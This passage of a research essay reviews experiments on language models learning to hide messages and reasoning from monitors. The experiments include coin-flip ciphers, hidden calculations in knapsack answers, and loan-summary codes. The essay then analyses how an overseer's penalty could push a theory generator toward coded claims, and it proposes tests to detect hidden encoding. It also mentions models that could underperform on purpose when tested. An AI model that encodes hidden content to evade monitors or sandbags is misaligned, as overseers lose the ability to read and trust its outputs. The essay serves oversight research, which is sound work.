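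The most systematic comparison is *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, by Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (September 2026). They tried to teach models to hide each step of an unrelated calculation in how an ordinary answer was written. Another model, GPT-5-mini, read the answer without knowing the code and rated from 1 to 10 how much it seemed to contain something that didn't belong.

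Schulz and colleagues call this steganographic reasoning. They compare it with its two component skills: messaging, where the prompt supplies the values, and encoded reasoning, where the model calculates in an openly illegible format.

For reinforcement learning, they used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had to track a value of 0 or 1 through five changes. The cover text was an answer to a short mathematics question. A program decoded the answer, and the reward was the fraction of values recorded correctly, reduced according to the monitor's suspicion. Correct formatting earned a small additional reward, and there was no KL penalty.

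The model learned encoded reasoning almost at once and messaging within about 100 training steps. Steganographic reasoning reached only 69% accuracy after 760 steps, where guessing gives 50%. Messaging faced the same monitor, so the need for an innocent-looking answer doesn't explain the difference. The model recorded the first value correctly but was close to chance from the third value on. Schulz and colleagues think the model was messaging here too, working out the first few values internally and then only writing them down.

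The model did no better when it could design its own code and a fresh copy of the model decoded the text. In this version, which used ten values, encoded reasoning reached 98% and messaging 99%, but steganographic reasoning stayed between 54% and 59% through the last test, at step 280.

A model fine-tuned on correctly encoded examples doesn't have to discover a code itself. The table shows how many training steps each model needed to record 95% of the values correctly, or its accuracy at the end of training if it didn't reach 95%. In the running sum, the model adds nine numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by 3, so guessing gives 33% accuracy. In the cup game, the model tracks a ball under one of five moving cups, so guessing gives 20%.

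| Model | Sum: messaging | Sum: hidden reasoning | Cups: messaging | Cups: hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | 40% after 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | 39% after 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | 52% after 21,000 | 1,900 | 50% after 19,000 |
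| Inkling | 1,000 | 36% after 2,000 | not tested | not tested |

Models learned encoded reasoning within 200 training steps in every case. Where they learned hidden reasoning, it took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as messaging. In the running sum, Qwen recorded no complete sequence correctly until step 4,300 and fewer than 10% until about step 9,500, but then passed 90% within about 900 more steps. A short training run that shows no hidden reasoning is therefore poor evidence about what a longer one would produce.

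### The knapsack exception

The results were very different when the cover text consisted of arbitrary choices. In the knapsack task, the model packs items with different weights and values into a bag with a weight limit. It is prompted to list a series of random packings and report the best one. No particular packing is expected, so the model can use its choices to record the hidden calculation without making the answer worse.

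With this cover text, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned nine-step steganographic reasoning within about twenty steps of reinforcement learning. Its accuracy rose from chance to 100%, while the monitor's average suspicion fell from 3.3 to 1.2. Of nine models given just a description and examples, only GPT-5.5 succeeded. Over 24 steps, it got 92% of the final answers right, compared with 46% when it had to answer without reasoning.

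Schulz and colleagues then rewarded only the final answer, because nobody would reward the hidden steps in ordinary training. The 35-billion-parameter model stayed near chance for all 40 training steps. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B reached 100% accuracy by step 30, and its hidden record of the intermediate values also became fully accurate, although this was not rewarded. The prompt described the code, so the model only had to learn to use it, not invent it. Its answers also looked more suspicious, with an average rating of 5.2 that fell to about 4 by the end of the run.

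### Whether the models used what they had hidden

A model could write an accurate hidden record without reasoning through it, by calculating the values internally and writing them down afterwards. Schulz and colleagues tested for this by error injection. They changed one hidden value in an answer the model had written and had the model continue from there. The error should affect the later values if the model relies on the record, but those values should still be correct if it calculates them separately.

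In the two knapsack runs trained by reinforcement learning, 84% and 71% of the later values were consistent with the error. For the fine-tuned Qwen model, the share depended on where the error was. In the running sum, only 2.5% of the later values were consistent with an error in the first position, compared with 45% for the fourth position and between 80% and 95% for positions after that. The model could apparently do the first three or four steps internally and needed the record for the rest. The failed reinforcement learning run, which recorded only the first values correctly, fits this limit.

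Two models with the same training could respond differently to an error in the running sum. For Inkling-Small, 53% of later values followed the error and 24% returned to the correct sequence. For Nemotron-3-Super, 28% followed the error and 43% returned. Schulz and colleagues describe the evidence that successful models reason through their hidden text as good but not conclusive, because a model may behave unusually when someone has altered its text.

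Zolkowski and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4.5 did slightly better on a direction-tracking task when it tried to hide its reasoning in the answer, with about 75.6% correct instead of 72.1%. Schulz and colleagues also re-examined this result. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so they tested seven similar models and found an improvement in two. Much of this improvement came from extra information about the task in the encoding instructions. Some remained when they gave the comparison group the same information, but a decoder could not recover the correct steps from the text better than chance. A better final answer is therefore not enough to show that a model used hidden reasoning.

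Schulz and colleagues intend their results as an upper bound on what current models can learn, because they told the models what to do and chose simple calculations. They give two reasons why the bound could be too low. First, a code they didn't try might be easier to use in any text. Second, they applied their strongest training methods only to models below the frontier, and in each setting the more capable model was the one that learned. The monitor wasn't given the codes. With them, it could have decoded the formatting-based ones directly.

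### Why the results differ

The table compares the reinforcement learning and repeated imitation experiments. "Reader" means the model that had to use the text.

| Experiment | Purpose of the text | Reader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | Messaging | Classifier in training | No code |
| User's age group, GPT-3.5 | Messaging | Fine-tuned copy | No code; obvious hints when allowed |
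| Demographic groups, sender and receiver | Messaging | Receiver | Suggestive wording |
| Multiplication | Reasoning | The same model | Replaced words |
| Coin flips | Reasoning | The same model | Visible cipher in one of three final runs |
| Characters' names | Reasoning | The same model | Mostly replaced words, including for new names |
| Illegible mathematics | Reasoning | The same model | Nonsense that barely helped |
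| Hidden values in a mathematics answer | Messaging | A program or a copy of the model | Steganography |
| Hidden calculation in a mathematics answer | Reasoning | The same model | Failed after the first values |
| Hidden calculation in a knapsack answer | Reasoning | The same model | Steganography |

Much of the disagreement comes from exploration, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already writes occasionally. "Times" is a likely alternative to a multiplication sign, so the arithmetic model soon found it. A consistent new letter for "heads" is much less likely. If a model wrote a usable code in one answer out of 100,000 (our own figure), then with 256 answers per batch, as in the coin experiment, a code would turn up about once in 390 batches. The researchers found that the model learned faster when they added ready-made solutions to its training batches,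 and quickly and reliably when the prompt suggested a code.

The wording of a prompt can also accidentally provide a starting point. In an early version of the names experiment, the prompt included an instruction to answer in lower case. The model began to write the characters' names in lower case too, which got them past the monitor.

How much of the text earns its own feedback also matters. In the first knapsack run, the model earned credit for each of nine hidden values. When only the final answer was rewarded, the same model learned nothing in the same number of steps. Skaf and colleagues likewise based their penalty on the number of forbidden strings, so each replacement could raise the reward. But Roger's smooth illegibility score shows that frequent feedback isn't enough either.

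A code is also useless until its reader has learned it. In the film-review experiment, GPT-2 gained nothing from a new convention until BERT had learned it, and BERT couldn't learn it until GPT-2 used it consistently. In the coin task, one model both wrote and read the letters, so the same training updates could improve both skills. According to Karpov, *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models* found something similar with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Reinforcement learning failed to produce three-bit messages, although other experiments in the same study produced messages of up to 32 bits when the two sides had coordinated beforehand.

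A test can also miss a hidden message because the reader can't decode it. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, examined 7,200 texts by models that they had prompted, not trained, to hide messages. In 168 of these, a program could reconstruct a message that the model acting as decoder had missed. From the same 158 texts, whose messages the program had confirmed, Gemini-3.5-Flash recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude-Haiku-4.5 one. So when a classifier performs at chance, as in Roger's experiments, the text may still contain a code that the classifier can't read.

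Tailor and colleagues also changed one character of the hidden message in 58 texts that Gemini had decoded correctly. Gemini returned the original message 44 times and the new one only four times. It may have inferred a likely word from part of the code. If so, its score overstated how closely it read the text.

The model's freedom to choose the cover text best explains the difference between the knapsack task and the others. When a model hides a calculation in a mathematics answer, it has to recover the last hidden value, calculate the next one, encode it and continue a sensible answer, all at nearly the same time. Schulz and colleagues suggest that this is too much for one pass through the network, though they didn't test this directly. In the knapsack task, any packing will do, so choosing one doesn't compete with the hidden calculation. Results from *StegoBench*, a benchmark of 18 ways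 to hide information in text, fit this explanation. Fine-tuning succeeded when the encoding required only local choices between words, and was much less reliable when the encoding required control over the text's structure or overall statistics. Larger models were often no better than smaller ones.

Schulz and colleagues warn that the transcripts of AI agents are full of arbitrary choices, such as variable names. Theories also contain such choices, including the order in which they list causes.

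## What an overseer's penalty would do to a hypothesis generator

The models that swapped words or invented ciphers did so in training runs where plain wording lowered the reward. The posterior score has no such deduction, but developers could add one. Suppose that a monitor reads every theory text and flags the ones it objects to, and that the developers subtract λ from the log reward of each flagged text. A GFlowNet trained on this reward has a new target:

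target(theory) ∝ prior(theory) × likelihood(data | theory) × e^(−λ × flag)

Here flag is 1 for a flagged text and 0 for any other. We measure λ in nats, so λ = 10 divides a flagged text's weight by about 22,000. Unflagged texts keep their weights. Probabilities must sum to 1, so the probability that flagged texts lose goes to the unflagged ones in proportion to their weights. This happens even in an exact posterior sampler, which doesn't search for ways around the monitor. If an unflagged text makes the flagged claim in coded form, its probability rises too.

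### Two cases with the same penalty

Suppose the factory's monitor flags any theory that attributes pump failures to the staff, and the generator could write any of three competing texts. We made up this example and its weights. The plain text is "the night crew's pumps fail more often". The coded text is "pumps with quiet seals fail more often", where the scorer has learned to read "quiet seals" as "serviced by the night crew". The third text omits the crew and attributes the failures to humidity.

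In the first case humidity explains the failures fairly well, and the three weights are 0.9, 0.001 and 0.099. In the second case it explains them badly, and the weights are 0.999, 0.001 and 0.000001. With λ = 10, the shares change as follows:

| | Humidity fits fairly well: before | After | Humidity fits badly: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 90% | 0.04% | 99.9% | 4.3% |
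| Coded version | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% | 96% |
| Omission | 9.9% | 99% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

A reward maximiser writes whichever text has the highest weight after the penalty. In the first case it always omits the crew, so it never produces the code. In the second case it always writes the code. But if the coded weight of 0.001 is spread over 1,000 different coded phrasings, each has a weight of 0.000001, while the plain statement still has 0.000045. A sampler still writes one of the coded phrasings 96% of the time, but a maximiser compares single texts, so it writes the plain statement despite the penalty.

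Without a penalty, the coded version has a lower weight than the plain one because its wording is about 10 bits less probable under the prior. A penalty of 10 nats (14.4 bits) on the plain version would more than offset this difference, as would any penalty above about 7 nats. Whether the generator then encodes the claim or drops it depends on how much the claim improves the fit.

More data can turn the first case into the second. Suppose knowing about the night crew improves predictions by 0.02 bits per record. After another 1,000 records, the plain and coded versions have each gained 20 bits on the humidity theory. The coded version's share rises from 1% to 96%, although the penalty and the odds between the plain and coded versions stay the same.

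Raising the penalty doesn't help either, because the coded share in the second case approaches 99.9% as λ grows. A penalty on wording therefore does the most damage when the data can't be explained without the forbidden content. In the audits that Bengio and colleagues have in mind, an explanation that involves a scheming agent should show up in the Explainer's statements. But if such an agent had produced the data, a penalty on statements about scheming agents would create the second case.

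If the monitor also understands the code, the penalty reduces the probability of both versions by the same factor, and in the second case the plain statement keeps about 98% of the probability. The developers would still not have removed the claim, but people could read it.

We saw earlier that an exact sampler's choice among equivalent wordings carries no information about the records, and this remains true if the monitor judges only the text. The generator uses "quiet seals" equally often for any two factories about which it makes the same claim, though the phrase makes that claim hard for a person to read. If the monitor also sees the records and flags a phrase for some factories but not others, the choice of wording then depends on the records.

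### Whether real training reaches the penalised target

The shares in the table assume perfect training. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested how closely several methods approach a similar target. They wanted a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to produce only responses with a given feature, such as a Chinese character or a mention of goblins, and to keep the relative frequencies of those responses unchanged. The features in the 21 tasks normally appear in between about 1 in 10 and 1 in 100,000 of the model's responses. For the GFlowNet, they multiplied the weight of every response without the feature by 10⁻⁸, a penalty of 18.4 nats.

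No method matched the target closely on a small budget. With small budgets, the trained samplers mostly failed to produce the feature even 10% of the time. High errors usually came from the rarest features, for which training found few examples. In our second case only about one text in 1,000 escapes the monitor, so a real generator might also take a long time to find the coded version. Xun and colleagues measured fidelity to the target, not hidden encoding, so their results bear on whether a real generator would behave as our arithmetic predicts, but not on whether a code would be readable.

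### How the language-model experiments compare

In the experiments, as with a penalised generator, a text earns reward by helping its reader get something right, so dropping the forbidden content can lower the reward. In the reward formula that Skaf and colleagues used for the coin flips, a correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one in the right format earned 0.1, so a model that wrote empty reasoning and guessed would average 0.55. A model that reasoned plainly and used 20 forbidden strings would lose 0.78 and keep 0.22. A working cipher kept nearly the whole point. (The totals are our own arithmetic.) The cipher was therefore the best option, as in the second case, but guessing also scored higher than plain reasoning, which may be one reason some runs stalled.

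A theory generator could face a stronger incentive, because the reward for a correct coin flip never exceeds 1, while the log likelihood that a flagged claim adds can keep growing with the number of records.

The comparison is weakest on the source of the penalty. The researchers deliberately added a severe one to the reward. The coin-flip deduction could reach almost 1, which with a KL weight of 0.001 corresponds to a λ of nearly 1,000 at the optimum, though training stops well before that point. In the Scientist AI designs, λ is zero because the objective doesn't penalize any theory for its content, so the plain statement keeps its 90% or 99.9% and the coded version stays at 0.1%. A scorer that responds to wording could still reward a code by the routes discussed earlier, but results from models that were avoiding a penalty aren't evidence that it would.

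A coded theory also helps only if the scorer can decode it. The coin-flip model read its own letters, but a theory is read by the scorer. In Anwar and colleagues' terms, the scorer is the Receiver and the monitor is the Sentinel, and the penalised reward favours texts that are useful to the Receiver without alerting the Sentinel. If the scorer can't decode "quiet seals", the phrase adds nothing to the likelihood and the coded version loses almost all its weight. In the second case, the plain statement then keeps about 98% even after the penalty. The experiments therefore apply best to a scorer that learns alongside the generator and could learn to decode the phrase.

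How much a theory can hide depends partly on its length. In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023), Roger and Greenblatt estimated that it would be very hard for a language model to encode more than 3 bits per kilobyte of text if developers paraphrased its output and penalised abnormal writing. At that rate, a 200-character theory could hide about 0.6 bits, which leaves little room for a list of failed pumps. A one-kilobyte theory could still indicate which of eight forbidden causes is the right one, and theories of any length could hide more if they weren't paraphrased.

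The generator's task is also closer to passing on a message than to reasoning through hidden text, and the models that Schulz and colleagues trained learned to pass on messages much faster. Unlike the models in the messaging experiments, the generator has to work out from the records that the night crew matters, but it can do that inside the network and write only the conclusion. The difficulty of hiding a long calculation in ordinary prose is therefore not much reassurance.

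Finally, training has to discover the code. In most of the experiments that succeeded, the model either had a description of the code or could use a familiar substitute. An unpretrained generator would have less to start from. A GFlowNet can learn from texts it didn't write, which helps if those texts contain codes, but the likely sources don't. For example, Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system all existing scientific theories as candidates, so that it doesn't miss a good one. Those theories are in plain language, so they would help the generator find the plain statement and the omission but do little to help it find the code.

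Schulz and colleagues say that nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model, and they offer three possible explanations: current training puts little direct pressure on the chain of thought, models have too little control over it, or the skill is hard to learn. The first explanation may not apply to a hypothesis generator, because its theory text is its output and training scores it directly.

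So the experiments support concern when the generator is penalized, the scorer learns, and the permitted theories explain the data badly. If any of these conditions is missing, the case for concern is much weaker, and without a penalty the main lesson of the experiments doesn't apply.

### How a penalty could enter unnoticed

Developers could add a penalty without thinking of it as one, for example by using human ratings of readability. These ratings would lower the score of "q7Zx", but, like a language-model prior, they could penalise a dense but honest equation and fail to penalise a fluent code. Skaf and colleagues point out that companies that show users a model's reasoning already have a commercial motive to make it agreeable, and that DeepSeek has rewarded coherence during training. They also worry that penalising something minor, such as profanity, could teach a model to conceal more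 serious things. Their experiment with unseen names gives this some support, although it penalised only names.

Filtering out dangerous theories can also lead to coded ones. Bengio and colleagues also want a guardrail on the system's own answers, and they propose a similar check on suggested experiments. Such a filter doesn't change the generator's weights. But if the system draws a new theory whenever the filter rejects one, the theories that reach the user follow the penalised target with an infinite λ. In the second case, 99.9% of them would be coded. The 2026 design returns "no prediction" instead of drawing again, so the user would see a refusal on all but about one query in 1,000 and could tell that the filter was blocking something.

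The filter does change the generator if developers later fine-tune it on the theories that passed. Xun and colleagues use this procedure as their baseline, because imitating only the accepted texts trains a model towards its own distribution restricted to those texts. A well-meaning team could do this by archiving approved theories and training the next version on them.

Bengio and colleagues have a rule that would prevent some of this. Developers may not train the Predictor with any signal that rewards or penalises it for the consequences of deploying its answers, and they may choose between saved versions of the network only by measures computed from the fixed training data. The restriction on choosing versions would stop a team from imposing a penalty outside the loss by discarding a version whose theories alarmed someone. But the rule applies to the Predictor, and the Explainer writes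 the statements. The rule also concerns consequences, and a complaint that a theory is hard to read arguably isn't about them. Bengio and colleagues separately require the prior and the data to serve purely as evidence about the world, and their guarantees don't cover an engineered prior.

A penalty may be easiest to miss in the prior. Suppose the developers use a chat model as the prior, and an earlier team fine-tuned that model on human approval with a KL penalty of weight β. If raters scored statements that blame staff one point lower, β was 0.1, and that training reached its optimum, the prior already contains a factor of e^(−10) against the plain statement. This is the same penalty as in the two cases, even though nobody added a monitor when training the generator. The short-term Scientist AI plan starts from an existing frontier model, so its developers would need to know what that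 model's earlier training discouraged.

### Direct evidence on theory generators

A limited search found no experiment that tested a GFlowNet-trained or posterior-rewarded theory generator for hidden encoding, with or without a penalty. Such a test may exist, but the search turned up only work on language models' reasoning and messages. The case for concern therefore rests on the arithmetic and on the comparison with those models.

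Some existing systems come close to the generator in question. *GFlowPO* (2026) trains a language model with a GFlowNet objective to write prompts for another model, though these prompts are instructions rather than theories about data. Its initial target was the likelihood of the training examples times a reference language model's prior, a product with the form of a posterior over texts. The researchers found that the likelihood was only weakly correlated with test accuracy on most tasks, so they replaced it with the number of training examples answered correctly. This change greatly limits what a generator could gain by using a code. With 1,000 examples, going from 500 correct answers to 1,000 doubles the reward, which adds one bit, and going from one to 1,000 adds about 10. Under a penalty of 14.4 bits, a generator with this reward would usually gain little from encoding a flagged claim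 and would drop it.

GFlowNets that produce theories have mostly produced graphs. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), a thesis, uses them to sample Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how variables depend on each other, from the posterior given a data set. A graph has no phrasing to vary, but the generator still chooses between graphs that fit equally well, so it could hide information in that choice. The thesis also samples the networks' numerical parameters, whose later digits leave more room for hidden information. The natural language autoencoders write prose for a reader that is being trained, but they use reinforcement learning instead of posterior sampling. The search found no system that combined prose theories, posterior sampling and a scorer that learns, the combination in which an added penalty would matter most.

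## Testing a generator for hidden information and changing its objective

Developers can run several tests to check whether their generator hides information. Most need only the generator, its scorer and a separate language model to rewrite text. Each test misses some kinds of hidden information.

### Rewriting a theory and scoring it again

If a theory's score comes from its meaning, a rewrite that keeps the meaning should score about the same. Suppose the scorer gives a set of pump records a log likelihood of −1,000 bits under the generator's theory. (The pump figures in this section are again our own.) The testers then have the theory rewritten by a language model that took no part in the training, and the log likelihood falls to −1,018 bits. Some loss is normal because few rewrites are perfect. To estimate how much, the testers also ask engineers to write theories about the same pumps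 and have the same model rewrite those. If the engineers' theories lose 3 bits on average, the testers still have to explain the other 15 bits.

A code would explain these results, but so would lost nuance. The rewriter may have changed "above about 70% humidity" to "in damp rooms", and the engineers' theories may have lost less only because they were vaguer. The comparison theories should therefore be about as long and detailed as the generator's. The testers can also list every claim that the rewrite dropped or changed, put those claims back in plain words and score the text again. If the loss shrinks to about 3 bits, lost nuance was the cause.

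Repeating the test on pumps the generator never saw also helps. A code that lists which recorded pumps failed is useless for new ones, so the extra loss should disappear there. A missing humidity threshold would make predictions worse for new pumps too. But a coded regularity, such as "quiet seals" meaning the night crew, would also help with new pumps, so this check can't distinguish it from nuance.

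Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their natural language autoencoders. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled the bullet points or translated the text into French, and then had the reconstructor rebuild the activations. The reconstructions got only slightly worse. If a code were developing, we'd expect that drop in quality to grow over training, but it didn't. Removing contradictory claims or cutting the description to two or three sentences did much more damage, but both rewrites deleted content, so the researchers don't count that damage as clear evidence of a code.

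A small loss is reassuring only if the rewriter would have destroyed a code. Anwar and colleagues tested whether rewriting destroys codes in summaries of loan applications. They fine-tuned a language model to hide an applicant's nationality, English or Welsh, in the summary, and to decide the loan from the summary alone. In this artificial data set, nationality fully determined the right decision, while the financial facts gave the right answer only about 70% of the time. The model decided every case correctly with each of the six codes they tried. They then rewrote 1,000 summaries per code, once with a mild prompt and once with an aggressive prompt that asked the rewriter to disrupt every possible hidden channel.

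| What carried the nationality | Correct after mild rewriting | Correct after aggressive rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or lower case | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral summary or invented risk categories | 100% | 95% |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% |

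The mild rewriter removed only the code that used active and passive sentences. The aggressive one disrupted all four codes in formatting and wording, but it also damaged the content of 12% to 24% of the summaries, depending on the code. In one case, it changed annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly expenses of the same amount. Neither rewriter did much to the last two codes, because their messages were in the summaries' claims.

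Anwar and colleagues planted these codes deliberately, and they note that codes that arise during training may be messier and easier to remove. Still, a faithful rewrite of a pump theory will keep the choice between blaming the seal and blaming the gasket, along with any message encoded in that choice.

The rewriting test also misses every message that the scorer doesn't use, such as a list of failed pumps in a program's comments.

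### Checking the proportions of equivalent wordings

Messages that the scorer ignores can still show up in how often the generator uses each wording, provided that the developers know which posterior it should match. Take two wordings of the same theory, w₁ and w₂, and a scorer that responds only to meaning. For any records D, an exact sampler satisfies

log2 q(w₁ | D) − log2 q(w₂ | D) = log2 prior(w₁) − log2 prior(w₂)

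The likelihood and the constant Z have cancelled, so this check avoids the difficulty of estimating log Z, which weakened the residual bound. Testers can also compute the probability that a language model assigns to a text it didn't write, so they will notice if the generator avoids a wording for some factories.

Two of the four wordings of the humidity theory had prior shares of 0.4 and 0.1, a difference of 2 bits in log probability. The generator's probabilities for these two wordings should also differ by 2 bits for every factory. If they differ by 3 bits for factories where the north wing had the most failures and by 1 bit for the others, the choice of wording reveals something about the wings. A difference of 3 bits for every factory would be a stylistic preference and would reveal nothing about the wings.

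Hidden information is harder to detect for testers who can only collect samples. Suppose the generator uses the four wordings in shares of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 for half of the factories, and 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 for the other half. Averaged over all the factories, these shares match the prior exactly, but each theory reveals about 0.04 bits about which half its factory belongs to. The testers would need roughly 300 theories to detect this reliably, and they would have to guess the right way to divide the factories.

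If the scorer does respond to wording, the testers can add the measured difference in log likelihood to the right-hand side of the equation. If the generator then satisfies the equation, it is behaving as its objective specifies, and any code comes from the objective. If it doesn't, the training is at least partly at fault.

The test covers only the wordings somebody thought to compare. A theory of 20 sentences with four wordings each has about a trillion versions, too many to test. Swapping one sentence at a time is feasible but can miss a code that depends on several sentences together. The test also cannot detect a generator that uses an encrypted message to make its random choices, because the proportions would be exactly right. The remedy is to draw the random numbers outside the generator and always take its first draft.

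### Comparing what two readers can do with the same text

The steganographic gap is how much more a text helps the Receiver, who may know the code, than the Sentinel, who doesn't. Measuring it doesn't require knowing what normal text looks like. Anwar and colleagues argue that someone hides a message so that a reader can act on it, and so the message should show in what that reader can do. An auditor only needs a task with known answers that both readers can attempt with and without the text. Dividing the gap by the Receiver's improvement gives a normalised version:

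normalised gap = 1 − (Sentinel's improvement / Receiver's improvement)

A value of 0 means that both readers gained equally, and 1 means that only the Receiver gained anything.

In one experiment, the researchers trained three models on the coin-flip task. The first reasoned plainly, the second wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and the third could also use "East" for heads and "West" for tails. With the four-word model as Receiver and the two-word model as Sentinel, the four-word model's reasoning raised its own accuracy by 52 percentage points and the two-word model's by 37, a normalised gap of 0.29. The gap rose to 0.92 when the plain model replaced the two-word model as Sentinel. With the two-word model as Receiver and the plain model as Sentinel, the gap was 0.70. The Sentinel lacked two codewords in both this pairing and the first, so counting unknown words is a poor substitute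 for measuring what the Sentinel can do.

In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher about programs with a secret trigger. The task was to recover the trigger from the reasoning. The gap grew as the number of training examples rose from 2,000 to 6,000, but it was smaller when the Sentinel was based on GPT-4.1 than when it was based on GPT-5. A Sentinel related to the generator may thus pick up part of its code and make the text look more open than it is. In the coin-flip experiment, the gap also shrank when the Sentinel reasoned for longer, because it more often worked out what "Sun" and "Moon" meant.

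The same text can also have a large gap on one task and almost none on another. Anwar and colleagues encoded solutions to mathematics problems with Rot13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet but leaves digits alone. A Sentinel could still get the answers from the numbers, so the gap for solving the problems stayed near zero. The gap rose sharply when the task was detecting whether the text contained a remark about being tested.

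For the pump generator, the Receiver would be the scorer and the natural task would be predicting which pumps fail. Suppose a theory improves the scorer's predictions for new pumps by 60 bits and the Sentinel's by 45 bits. The gap is 15 bits, or 0.25 when normalised. The testers should add other tasks, such as naming the wing with the most failures. If the scorer ignores the wording, they need a different Receiver, such as a fresh model trained to guess facts about factories from the generator's theories.

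An ordinary language model is an inexpensive Sentinel, but it would miss codes that every language model can read and that still mislead people. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to write gloomy loan summaries for English applicants and cheerful ones for Welsh applicants, without naming the nationality. A copy without this training read the tone just as well, and both made the right decision 88% of the time. The gap wasn't positive, so the summaries weren't steganographic by the researchers' definition. Such a Sentinel would also miss the word "mossy", which a language model could associate with the north side of a building. Anwar and colleagues suggest using human auditors, or models that approximate human understanding, as a fixed reference, which also fits our definition of hidden information better.

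A positive gap doesn't prove that there is a code either. On the six loan codes in the table, the gap was between 27 and 52 percentage points, so the test detected even the two that survived rewriting. But for the code in the headings, part of the gap came from the summaries being longer and more analytical than those the Sentinel had trained on. When the Sentinel was asked to rewrite each summary in its own style first, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%. The test can also miss a code, because a Receiver that recognises the test could perform badly on purpose, and a message that matters only months later may have no effect on the task.

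### Checking what the scorer takes words to mean

None of these tests looks directly at whether the scorer understands "humid" as people do. Bengio and colleagues propose checks for this in their 2026 paper but haven't run them. Applied to the factory, the checks would look something like this:

- Paraphrase and translation. "Room 12 is humid", "the air in room 12 is damp" and a French version should get nearly the same probability.
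- Contradiction and entailment. "Room 12 is humid" and "room 12 is dry" shouldn't both be probable, and "room 12 is humid and has old pumps" can't be more probable than "room 12 is humid".
- Minimal pairs, which differ in one respect only. "Room 12 is humid" should behave differently from "the technician wrote that room 12 is humid", especially if the technician is unreliable.
- Unfamiliar uses. If the training data contain some kind of statement mostly as people's claims, the testers should see what happens when the same statement appears as a fact.

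Paraphrasing would not reveal a shift in meaning that affects every synonym. If "humid", "damp" and the French word all stood for the north side of the building, the three probabilities would still agree. A minimal pair that includes a measurement is better at exposing such a shift. The testers describe a north-side room where the hygrometer reads 30% and a south-side room where it reads 90%, and ask which is humid.

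They should ask these questions with the factory's own theories in the prompt, because a local convention might appear only when those theories are present. Semantic anchoring penalises this kind of convention least. Each check also covers a single statement, so a scorer could pass them all and still respond to word order.

### Scoring several rewrites of each theory

A developer can also build the rewriting test into the reward. Instead of scoring a theory text z as the generator wrote it, the scorer reads n versions of it, z₁ to zₙ, and training uses the average:

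score(z) = log2 prior(z) + (1/n) × Σ log2 likelihood(data | zᵢ)

Suppose that a particular wording raises the log likelihood by 18 bits and that no rewrite preserves the effect. If the developers average the score over ten versions, including the original, the gain falls to 1.8 bits. If they leave the original out, the gain is zero, so the objective no longer rewards the wording.

The developers have to average the log likelihoods. If they average the likelihoods and then take the logarithm, the one version with the code dominates the average, because its likelihood is 2^18 times that of each other version. About 14.7 of the 18 bits would remain.

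Ten versions need ten rewrites and ten scorings, so training takes much more compute. The generator would also drift towards less precise claims that are hard to garble. For example, a humidity threshold that improves the fit by 2 bits would add almost nothing to the score if rewriters usually dropped it. And an aggressive rewriter that confuses months with years would randomly lower the scores of theories that contain no hidden information.

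The method can't remove a message carried by a theory's content, for the same reason that the rewriting test can't detect one. The rewriter also must not be trained alongside the generator, or it might learn to preserve the code. Where the method works, the likelihood again depends almost entirely on meaning, and posterior sampling then removes the messages that the scorer ignores.

For the coin-flip codewords, Anwar and colleagues instead trained a small model to paraphrase the reasoning, rewarding it for reducing the gap and penalising it if the Receiver's answer changed. Deleting the code would have changed the answers, so the paraphraser had to make the information usable by the Sentinel, and it nearly eliminated the gap. A similar rewriter might turn "quiet seals" back into "the night crew", which would be more useful to an engineer than a text with the phrase removed. Training it would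 require a Receiver that can read the code and a Sentinel that is a good proxy for a person.

In tandem training, a 2025 method, a frozen weaker model writes some of the words while the stronger model trains, so text fails if only the stronger model can continue it. Tandem training lowered the stronger model's performance, although it stayed above the weaker model's.

### Changing the language, the prior and the scorer

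Writing theories as programs completely removes the reward for wording, but it limits which theories the generator can express. "The night crew skips the seal inspection when it is short of staff" is a good theory, but a program can use it only if the records include staffing and inspections. If the theory is in English, a scorer with general knowledge can fill in what the records leave out. Developers might attach an English explanation to each program for the engineers, but the likelihood wouldn't depend on the explanation, so somebody would have to compare it with the code. Developers should also limit the number of digits in each constant.

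A language-model prior keeps the generator near ordinary prose, and the autoencoder experiments give some evidence that starting from such prose matters. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues skipped the initial training on readable summaries in early experiments, some runs produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. Even with that training and a KL penalty, the writing steadily got worse, and the researchers think that enough further training would probably lead to steganography. So if the penalty is weak, starting from readable prose may only delay the problem. A prior with full weight restrains the generator more, but it also penalises unusual equations that hide nothing, along with whatever the language model's earlier training discouraged.

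Keeping the scorer fixed prevents it from learning a private code with the generator, but also from learning anything else. No off-the-shelf model could have rebuilt activations from text, so the reader had to be trained along with the rest of the autoencoder. In the 2026 Scientist AI design, the Predictor learns about unobserved facts by assigning probabilities to the Explainer's statements, and a fixed Predictor could not learn this way. One compromise would be to update the scorer occasionally on theories written by people and on rewrites of the generator's theories, but never on the generator's own wording. The pump developers would then repeat the meaning checks after each update. We know of no experiment that tests this.

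### Keeping objections out of the reward

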